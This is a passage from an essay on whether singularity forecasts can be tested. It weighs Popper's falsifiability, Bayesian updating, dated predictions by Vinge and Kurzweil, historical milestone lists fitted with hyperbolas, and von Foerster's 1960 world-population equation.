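Anyone can check Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy against chip prices, but people who expect a singularity often make much less specific predictions. They can move the date if it passes, or point to another trend if one slows, so some critics think that nothing could count against the claim. The novelist Cory Doctorow introduced an interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, by writing that he was not sure whether the Singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system.

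### A claim with no date

The claim "a singularity will happen some day" cannot be shown to be false, because it gives no date. If the world of 2100 looks much like ours, believers can say that the singularity may come in 2200, and in 2200 they can name a later date. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a similar example, "unicorns exist", which nobody can show to be false because a unicorn that is not in one place may be in another.

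The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He contrasted Einstein's general relativity with Freud's psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory predicted how much the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars behind it. Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, and a different result would have counted against the theory. Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behavior. They could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it is acting on a repressed desire, and that another man who jumps in to save the child has sublimated the same desire.

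Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves is open to a similar complaint. Rapid progress fits the theory, but so does slow progress, which can mean that one technology is near the top of its curve and pressure for a replacement is building. Neither outcome therefore supports the theory until someone specifies how long a slow period may last.

But falsifiability alone is a poor guide to what to believe. The opposite claim, that no singularity will ever happen, is falsifiable, since a singularity would refute it. Popper's criterion therefore makes the denial scientific but not the undated claim, although any reason to doubt one is a reason to believe the other. A singularity would confirm the undated claim, so Bess was only half right when he called visions like Kurzweil's neither verifiable nor falsifiable. Popper did not think that untestable ideas were meaningless. He thought Copernicus's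 theory that the Earth goes round the sun made no falsifiable predictions at first and became scientific when later astronomers found ways to test it.

Physicists also accept some undated claims, such as that a particular uranium atom will decay some day. No observation could refute this claim, but it follows from a law of radioactive decay that they have tested on vast numbers of other atoms. A well-tested law about what would cause the singularity could support an undated claim about it in the same way, though Popper thought that history has no such laws.

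### Popper on trends and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. His main target was Marxism. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of the same mistake.

Popper first argues that a trend is not a law. If a law states that every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than one pound, and someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, we can predict that it will break. A trend only describes what has happened so far, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints passages in which Popper gives the example of Marx's trend toward an accumulation of the means of production, which nobody should expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.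 He thought historicists lacked the imagination to look for conditions under which their favorite trend would disappear.

Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas human history happens only once. Similarly, nobody who had watched just one caterpillar grow, however carefully, could predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

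This argument succeeds against Kurzweil's most ambitious claims, that the law of accelerating returns extends back to the beginning of the universe and that the Singularity is our destiny. These can't be tested because we have only one universe to observe. The argument is weaker against a claim about a narrow trend, because researchers can look for the conditions that keep the trend going. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They conclude that Moore's law depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A forecaster can state those conditions and say that the forecast no longer applies if they stop holding.

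The argument barely applies to Good's prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper considered conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") typical of science, and Good's prediction has that form. Designing a better AI system is also not a unique event, since engineers do it with every generation and the process can be observed more than once. Popper may also have been too quick to rule out historical laws. The philosopher Hudelson objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist.

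Popper's second argument is that nobody can predict the future course of history, because new knowledge changes it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover. A mathematician who could describe next year's proof in full, for example, would already have it.

The premise is true of the content of discoveries, but it does not follow that nothing else about them can be predicted. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which people predict fairly well, and insight, which they do not. Moore's law is mostly grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to steady progress. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. They thought that mathematicians had no good way to estimate when someone would prove it, and that its age suggested a proof was not imminent. This example supports Popper, but in 1976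 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to tell neighboring countries apart on any map. Someone who had predicted in 1950 that machines would one day help to prove famous conjectures would have been right without knowing any of that proof.

The singularity claim is a general prediction of this kind, about the pace of discovery and not its content. Popper's argument therefore counts against detailed descriptions of life in 2099, and against any precise date that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. It also exposes a weakness in Vinge's first published statement of the idea, from 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge was more certain that the Singularity would come than of the technical process behind it, which he called unpredictable and unimportant. Without a process, the claim describes only a trend,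 with no law to test or condition to check.

### Nordmann on extrapolation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, makes the more practical complaint that believers apply the growth curve of computer chips to everything else. In 2002, for example, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. If this continued, the argument ran, communication by thought would be as fast as speech by 2020. This ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send anything. Nordmann makes the same point about chips that take more and more measurements from one drop of blood. Doctors already have more data than they can use, and better diagnosis depends on advances in biology.

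He was right about the interfaces, which were still much slower than speech in 2020. But the forecast gave a quantity and a date and then failed, so it is a poor example of an untestable claim. Nordmann mainly objects that nobody holds the forecasters to account. Large research projects combine so many fields that experts have to take one another's statements on trust, and they have little incentive to challenge an exciting one. The remedy is to write predictions down and check them.

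Nordmann also doubts that technology has been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes and antibiotics, and in those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the development of computers. The comparison illustrates that transistor counts do not measure changes in human life, but its result depends heavily on which changes one counts. One reader who commented on the article had shared Nordmann's impression, but abandoned it after listing the changes he had seen since about 1957.

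The first reader added that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, because what matters is whether people can build an AI that improves itself. He was right, at least about an intelligence explosion. Nordmann's criticism weakens arguments from growth curves, but it hardly weakens the argument from a feedback loop.

### Faith, proof and odds

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord accuse believers in the Singularity of fideism, the view that people should believe some things without evidence or even against it. They consider claims that are "weighty" and "unseen", such as the claim that the Singularity will come within about a century, and allow three bases for believing them. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, which in the moderate version of their view must at least be "evident". Empiricists require direct perception of the thing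 or event. Anyone who has neither, they argue, is relying on faith, which may be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering.

The critics are right that nobody has proved the claim. Chalmers's argument is deductive, but its premises are far from evident, and he admits this about the most important one. The charge is fair when a believer claims certainty. Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any attempt to prevent it. Fisher and Severini distinguish this "strong" position from the "weak" position of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought such a transformation was likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. They argue that the strong position rests on something closer to faith in technology than to science.

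The charge fails against people who think a singularity is only fairly likely. Nobody can perceive a future event, and proofs are rare outside mathematics. By the Bringsjords' standard, a seismologist who expects a major earthquake on a certain fault within a century would also be relying on faith, because the earthquake is weighty, unseen and impossible to prove. Yet the seismologist has evidence from the strain in the rock and the record of past earthquakes, which supports the forecast without proving it. Thorstad's demand for many excellent reasons is more sensible, since reasons can accumulate.

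For example, suppose someone thinks the odds that the singularity claim is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Researchers then observe something that had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The observation is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds double to 2 to 4, or 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, the claim is true in 20 and false in 80. The observation occurs in 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80, so the claim is true in 12 of the 36 worlds where the observation occurs, or 33%.

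If the researchers look and do not find it, 8 of the 20 worlds and 56 of the 80 remain. The odds fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%. Both results are evidence, though neither proves or refutes the claim. If finding something would raise the odds, looking and not finding it must lower them.

The same rule applies to the Bringsjords' own evidence. They counted a sharp toddler's ability to outdo any computer at conversation as evidence against the Singularity. If that lowered the odds, then today's language models, which easily converse better than a toddler, must raise them. How far they raise the odds is debatable, because such models would also be fairly likely if AI improved quickly without leading to a singularity. But critics who use a machine's failures as evidence against the claim cannot then call the claim untestable when a machine succeeds.

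Even the undated claim can lose probability over time if a believer divides that probability among particular periods. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 50% chance of ever happening, spread equally over the next ten decades. After one decade without a singularity, the probability that it will ever happen falls to 47%. After five it is 33%, and after nine it is 9%. Popper's complaint applies fully to someone who refuses to divide the 50%, because that person never has to lower it.

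### Three dated predictions

Predictions that give a date for a singularity are older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed. This is only weak evidence against the predictions of Vinge and Kurzweil, who had different reasons for them, but it shows that a prediction of this kind is easy to refute when it includes a date.

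**Vinge, 2005 to 2030.** Vinge gave calendar dates to avoid a habit that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out in AI enthusiasts, who for thirty years had been promising results within the next thirty. He based the dates largely on progress in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the time were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

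The prediction has two parts that could fail separately. The first fails if nobody has created greater-than-human intelligence by the end of 2030. The second, that the human era will end shortly afterwards, fails if such an intelligence arrives and human affairs go on for decades much as before. Judging the first part requires agreement on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge included superhuman intelligence in networks and in people working closely with computers, and he thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. A loose enough standard would therefore already have been met when he made the prediction. A better standard is his "weak superhumanity", a mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster.

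As of December 2026, the first part is still undecided. AI systems work much faster than people and surpass experts at some kinds of intellectual work but not all, and Vinge's window has four years left. If Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power are right, the necessary hardware already exists, since about $20,000 of chips now matches his highest estimate. Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if no Singularity was coming. It did not, but that is only weak evidence in his favor.

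He wrote only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the window, so a miss would not strictly refute him, but it would count against his account. If "surprised" means a one-in-ten chance, and superhuman intelligence is certain not to arrive by 2030 unless his account is right, then reaching 2031 without it would lower odds of 1:4 that he is right to 1:40.

Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The prediction is less testable than Armstrong and Sotala suggest when they cite it as needing no rewording, because the result depends on who the judges are and how long they have. Language models can already pass for human in short chats, so a lenient version of the prediction has come true early. A strict version, which has three years left,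 would fail if skilled judges could still reliably pick out the best machines after hours of questioning at the end of 2029. Passing the strict version would be a milestone in AI but would not amount to a singularity.

**Kurzweil, 2045.** By his own figures, Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires computers that can do 10³⁵ calculations per second. The date is more than eighteen years away, but the trend in hardware already makes such computers look unaffordable. A dollar now buys half a trillion calculations per second. If that number keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a dollar will buy about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ in 2045, and the necessary computers would cost roughly 700,000 times the world's present annual output. With Kurzweil's lowest estimate of the brain's power, which is a hundred times smaller, they would still cost about 7,000 times that output.

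Kurzweil's number could be right only if the price trend accelerated hugely or intelligence were defined much more broadly. Even if the number is wrong, the singularity could still happen in 2045, because far less computing might be enough to end human affairs as we know them. His forecast is therefore easier to refute than the singularity claim it is supposed to express.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

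Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them escape death. Kelly proposed this in 2007 as the Maes–Garreau law, named after the AI researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. A colleague of hers said the dates matched for every forecaster, but nobody kept the data.

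Armstrong and Sotala checked the idea on predictions of human-level AI. For the 55 predictions whose forecasters' life expectancy they could estimate, they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after, about nine would have. AI Impacts tested a later version of the same data. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger people, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

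These results are good evidence against the suspicion about human-level AI, but they leave it open for the singularity. AI Impacts notes that wishful thinking should be stronger for events that might save the forecaster's life, such as mind uploading or the singularity, and human-level AI alone would not obviously do that. Kurzweil's own date of 2045 fits the suspicion poorly, since he was born in 1948 and will be 97 by then, unless he counts on medicine to keep him alive. A forecaster's motive cannot make a forecast false, but the date is worthless as evidence if it was determined by hope rather than information.

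Armstrong and Sotala found a more troubling pattern in the database. Predictions often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column and had not compared experts with non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 36% still lay 10 to 25 years ahead, and the figure was 54% among researchers working on general AI. A date that far away is near enough to attract interest, but few people will remember to check it. If every new group of forecasters chooses such a date, their forecasts together amount to an undated claim, even though each one names a year. The remedy is to check predictions once their dates have passed, and 15 of those that Armstrong and Sotala examined had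 already failed.

### What a failure would refute

When a predicted event does not happen on time, the people who predicted it rarely give up the theory behind the date, and sometimes they are right not to. In the nineteenth century, the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws, assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, calculated that planet's position and found Neptune there. Popper approved, because the extra assumption led to a new prediction that could have failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that if the planet had not been there, astronomers would have blamed something else, such as the atmosphere or an unseen belt of asteroids, and still kept Newton's laws. In his view, scientists abandon a major theory when the research built on it gradually stops making progress, not after one failed test.

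Singularity forecasts should be judged the same way. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, a forecaster could legitimately repair the forecast by explaining that a chip shortage held AI back and predicting how fast AI will improve once new factories open. It would not be legitimate to reply only that the singularity is taking longer than expected, or to blame one of Chalmers's defeaters without saying which.

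Critics' curves can fail too. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected the share of people online to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. His estimate of the ceiling was wrong, but a ceiling must exist because the share cannot exceed 100%. Likewise, the failure of a growth curve refutes that curve but does not settle whether machines can set off an intelligence explosion.

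| Version of the claim | Example | What would count against it | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | A singularity will happen some day | No single observation. Long periods without one lower the odds, as would evidence that machines cannot greatly surpass people | The bare possibility, at lower odds |
| Dated | Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 | The end of 2030 without greater-than-human intelligence, by a standard fixed beforehand | A later date, if new reasons and new predictions support it |
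| Conditional on a mechanism | Once AI systems do most AI research, each generation will improve on the last by at least as large a percentage | AI systems do most of the research and the percentage gains keep shrinking | Superhuman AI that arrives by slower, ordinary progress |
| Curve-fitted | Kurzweil's double exponential for computing, or Heinz von Foerster's formula of 1960, which made world population infinite in November 2026 | New data that leave the curve by more than the measurement error, or that fit a rival curve better | Any argument that does not depend on the curve |

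## Evidence from lists of historical milestones

Kurzweil's chart of computing covers one industry for little more than a century. His larger claim is that evolution and technology have been speeding up since life began, and testing it requires a quantity that applies to cells as well as computers. He uses the time between major events, and reasons that if these intervals keep shrinking, progress is accelerating, whatever the events are.

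### The Countdown chart

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which appears early in his 2005 book, plots events from the origin of life to the telephone and the computer, including the first complex cells, upright walking, stone tools, agriculture and the wheel. Each event is a point whose horizontal position shows how many years ago it happened and whose height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both scales are logarithmic, so billions of years and single decades fit on the same page.

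For example, one list puts the invention of agriculture 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, about 4,900 years ago. The point for agriculture is therefore at 11,000 years on the horizontal axis and 6,100 years, the gap between the two milestones, on the vertical axis. The same list puts the industrial revolution 225 years ago and modern physics 100 years ago, so the point for the industrial revolution is at 225 and 125 years. Over the whole history of life, the points fall close to a straight line.

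Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the book contains three versions of the chart. Two are log-log charts and the third has an ordinary time axis. Korotayev, who studies long-term patterns in history, could not find the source of the data for the first version. The second log-log chart uses a list compiled by Modis, the physicist who had objected to Kurzweil's use of R².

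### Drum extends the line

In September 2005 Kevin Drum, a political blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, complained that the chart "cheats: it stops about 30 years ago". Drum already agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become truly intelligent. But when he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why the Singularity was supposed to be 40 years away rather than imminent.

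Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a log-log chart shouldn't be extended. A logarithmic time axis counts backwards from the present and can't continue into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show past acceleration, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one he had used to show how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and cell phones. When Kelly cited Drum's extension the following year, Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid".

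Kurzweil was right about the mathematics. A line that rises at 45 degrees on this chart means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago has a gap of 500 years after it, and an event a month ago has a gap of two weeks. The gap therefore reaches zero at the present, whenever someone draws the chart. By extending the line, Drum had assumed that the singularity was due in 2005.

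Suppose instead that each gap is half the time left until 2045. Seen from 2005, an event 1,000 years ago would have a gap of 520 years instead of 500, a difference too small to notice on the chart. An event ten years ago would have a gap of 25 years instead of five. The points would follow the straight line for billions of years and leave it only in the last century or so. The few most recent events therefore contain almost all the information about the date.

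But if the line can't be extended, the chart can't be used to predict a future event. The Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post about the book, pointed out that Kurzweil's title clearly suggests that there is something special about the present or the next 50 years. Kurzweil does accept extending a straight line on a semi-log chart, which has an ordinary time axis, but Modis's events formed a steepening curve when Korotayev plotted them that way. By Kurzweil's own rule, then, the milestones support no forecast, and the chart is at most evidence that important events have come faster and faster until now.

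### Why old events are far apart

Even that conclusion depends on how people choose the events. Someone who names one important event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago has a list with gaps of 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points lie on a straight line. A similar list made in 1500, with events from the years 500, 1400 and 1490, would have had the same gaps and the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1500.

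This pattern can arise without any acceleration. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate, but a historian's chance of listing an event is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 100 to 200 years ago, but each event in it is a tenth as likely to be listed, so both periods contribute the same number of events. The number of listed events per year then follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day the historian writes.

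The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), proposed this explanation for a list of his own. He had found that the main subjects of history books fit a series of dates before 2040, each half as far from 2040 as the one before. Counting in lifetimes of 80 years, he placed modern humans' departure from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the beginning of agriculture 128 lifetimes before, and the first commercial computers one lifetime before. He advised readers to be skeptical of the list because he wanted very much to see the end of the series and, having been born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040.

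Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies may give equal space in memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that printing had reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates of successive milestones would converge around 1540.

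*A Cute Gimmick* makes the same kind of list for 1906, with the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railroad 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. It judges that this list pointed to a singularity around 1945. It also questions why Kurzweil combined the telephone, electricity and radio into one event, when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Listed separately, about 15 years apart, they would not have fit his trend line.

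These examples show that forgetting could produce the pattern, but critics made up both lists to illustrate their point. A better test would use real chronologies compiled in different centuries. The date at which the gaps shrink to zero should be later in later lists if forgetting is responsible, but roughly the same in all of them if the acceleration is real. Henry Adams's prediction is a real early case, but it is little help in deciding between these explanations because, according to Korotayev, one version of the calculation gave 1921 and another 2025.

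Forgetting is unlikely to explain all of the apparent acceleration. *A Cute Gimmick* accepts that technology changes faster than living things evolve, and that recent technology has changed faster than ancient technology. But a list of memorable events can't show how much of the acceleration is real.

### How Modis made his list

Modis tried to reduce the role of personal choice by combining many lists. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he collected 302 events from 15 timelines and sorted them into periods, with longer periods for the more distant past. The events formed 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and he counted each cluster as one "canonical milestone". Kurzweil's version has 27 because he left out the Big Bang.

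Modis acknowledges the weaknesses of the data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole period with dates.

More seriously, the sorting itself favors a straight line. If the periods double in length as they go back, and each yields about one milestone, the gaps between milestones will also roughly double, even if the original events were spread differently. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses periods of this kind again for a newer list of 14 human milestones. Its "modern physics" milestone stands for a cluster of 19 events, including electricity, radio, the telephone, the airplane and the First World War. With narrower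 periods, the early twentieth century could have contained several milestones.

The newer list draws on 128 events. Sagan supplied some, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied 25, Modis and a colleague supplied another 25, and Modis took 25 more from ChatGPT and checked them. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. The order of events is also uncertain. On the older list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. On the newer list, fire was tamed first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago.

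In 2012 Modis raised the forgetting objection to his own work and admitted that fading memory alone could explain the pattern. In 2025 he replied that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his fitted curve depends mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance on, a period too short for much forgetting. This is a reasonable defense of those six, but it also means that the earlier milestones, whose span of billions of years makes the Countdown chart so impressive, contribute almost nothing to the forecast.

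### Two lists with the same curve

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about such lists until he compared Modis's with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov had listed 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no source in common. Modis relied on works in English, while most of Panov's sources were by Russian scientists. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has the same name and date in both lists.

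Korotayev divided one year by each gap to get a rate of milestones per year, and fitted a hyperbola to each list:

Modis: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The first formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, two centuries before it becomes infinite, and about one per millennium around the year 29. Each hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its rates. Korotayev concluded that the development of life and society has followed a real and very simple law.

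The agreement makes it unlikely that either author's personal taste produced the curve, but independent authors can share a bias. Both compiled their lists around 2000, and both would find it easier to list recent events than distant ones. If the pattern comes from the way people space their memories, lists of different events should still show the same curve.

The 99.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the gaps on Modis's list range from six billion years to 45 years. Every gap is between a third and nine-tenths of the age of the event before it, so the scatter is tiny compared with that range. Changing 2029 to 2000, the year from which Modis counted, gives a hyperbola that still accounts for about 99.9% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The fit is therefore no evidence for a singularity in 2029 over one when Modis finished his list, which is the date that forgetting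 would produce. Even if the age of each event were a random fraction of the age of the one before, the figure would usually be above 95%.

Other methods give other dates. Panov himself calculated that each gap was 2.67 times shorter than the last and put the singularity in 2004, while Sergey Grinchenko used his own list and got 1981. The pattern also depends on where the list starts. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found that development slowed during the first few billion years after the Big Bang, so a list that covers that period in detail would begin with gaps that get longer.

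Korotayev thinks 2029 marks a turning point after which development will slow down, not a singularity. He thinks the slowdown has already begun, several decades early, as it did with population growth. If he is right, a very good fit to past milestones is compatible with a slowdown, the opposite of what Kurzweil predicts.

### Milestones as combinations

A hyperbola describes the pattern without explaining it. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Three elements can form seven combinations: three single elements, three pairs and one triple. Larger combinations are less likely to succeed, so a combination of i elements counts only αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. The total for three elements is 3α + 3α² + α³, which equals (1 + α)³ − 1. For M elements it is (1 + α)ᴹ − 1, and if M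 is large, milestones arrive at about the rate

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)ᴹ

where ν is a constant that sets the time scale. Every new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which is 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. The rate itself, ρ, follows dρ/dt = βρ², with β = ln(1 + α). This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so the rate follows a hyperbola.

The model shows that a simple process could produce the curve, but it is weak evidence that this process did. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones, so they allow every combination. Taken literally, this assumption means that the origin of flowering plants could combine with the printing press to produce something new. The model also can't detect forgetting, since it takes the lists as they are.

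Bellina and colleagues quote Korotayev's dates of 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's, but their own fits give about 2058 (± 18 years) and 2016 (± 3 years). The 2016 date had passed nine years before they published it. They attribute the discrepancies to different fitting methods and say that the date depends heavily on where the data end.

The first date, 2058, is also based on a mistake. Modis counted years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues treat the same numbers as years before 2020, which puts the Internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995. Correcting this moves the date to about 2038.

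They attribute any such date to treating time as continuous, since the same model has no mathematical singularity when time advances in steps of fixed length, as in Ord's yearly example. They calculate that the next two milestones after the Internet will come in 2045 and 2065 (2025 and 2045 with the corrected dates). Because the second milestone falls after the singular date, they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the stepwise model.

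That conclusion is right for steps of fixed length, but each step in the forecast ends when the next milestone arrives. Each step multiplies the rate by 1 + β, or about 1.5, so each gap is two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting in 1995, the gaps are about 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and the infinite series adds up to 88 years. By Ord's theorem, this version does have a mathematical singularity, in about 2083, which is about 45 years later than in the continuous-time version.

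### The milestones due in 2025

Modis's list also led to a testable prediction. He wrote in 2012 that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His list has three for that century: modern physics around 1900, nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor around 1950, and the Internet in 1995. The prediction therefore required at least four milestones in 2025.

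To measure the change that each milestone brings, Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and that importance is change multiplied by the gap, the time to the next milestone. Change is then inversely proportional to the gap. He fitted two curves to the change values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. Both are functions of the milestone's number in the sequence rather than the calendar year. On the exponential, each gap is about half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series of doublings.

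| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential (2012) | S-curve (2012) | S-curve after counting AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

The exponential in the table fails even sooner than Modis's remark about 2025 implies. By 2022 it has a new milestone every six days, and less than a year later it becomes infinite, so it gives no value for 2025. An update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis), reported that none of the first three milestones the exponential predicted had appeared. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists no milestone after AI in 2023, so by his count 2025 had none and the exponential is wrong.

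The S-curve's prediction was closer than the exponential's, which had been 14 years too early. Modis (2022) used the S-curve to predict the next milestone around 2033, but he dates the arrival of AI to 2023, about ten years earlier. Because the amount of change credited to a milestone depends on the gap to the next one, AI's early arrival also increased the change that Modis credits to the Internet in 1995, although the 1995 milestone itself was the same.

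The result also depends on who chooses the milestones. In 2012 Modis mentioned a woman who had told him to include Facebook, and doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. His newer list groups social media with AI under 2023. Someone who preferred the exponential could have made social media a separate milestone and placed it near 2009, where an exponential trend would require one. Modis now calls the method a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

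Modis's forecast that change will soon slow down comes from the bell-shaped curve he chose, not from any slowdown in his list. From the Renaissance to AI, the gaps between his major milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none is longer than the one before. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. The length of the next gap should help to distinguish these possibilities. Modis expects the next milestone in about 2050, while Korotayev's hyperbola, if it continued toward 2029, would have put it in 2026.

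## Evidence from world population and economic output

World population is a better quantity for testing a growth curve than the gaps between historical milestones, because counting people does not require anyone to decide which events were important. In a famous 1960 calculation, three researchers at the University of Illinois found that world population would become infinite in November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That month has passed, and world population is about 8.3 billion, so growth did not continue along that curve.

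### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that human populations grow differently from animal populations because people communicate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space as they multiply, so their growth rate falls and their number levels off along a logistic curve. Communication lets people form coalitions against hunger and disease, and larger coalitions may be more effective. If so, the growth rate should rise with the size of the population.

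Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate was proportional to some power of the population, and let the data determine the power. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The typical difference between the equation and the estimates was 7%, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. Because 0.99 is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(T − t), and the growth exponent r is about 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

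Extended into the past, the equation also gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out themselves and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

The exact day was partly a joke. Drawing on a *New York Times* report of the period, Xataka's *El día que Claude y Microsoft están caídos en el planeta* (2026) says that von Foerster looked for a suitable date within the margin of error and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the 5.5-year margin of error is too wide to identify a particular day.

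It is less clear how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that the original wording had them choking. He also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article with a straight face and never wrote about population again. His intentions don't affect the test, though, because the equation gives a population for every year that can be compared with the data.

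### What happened instead

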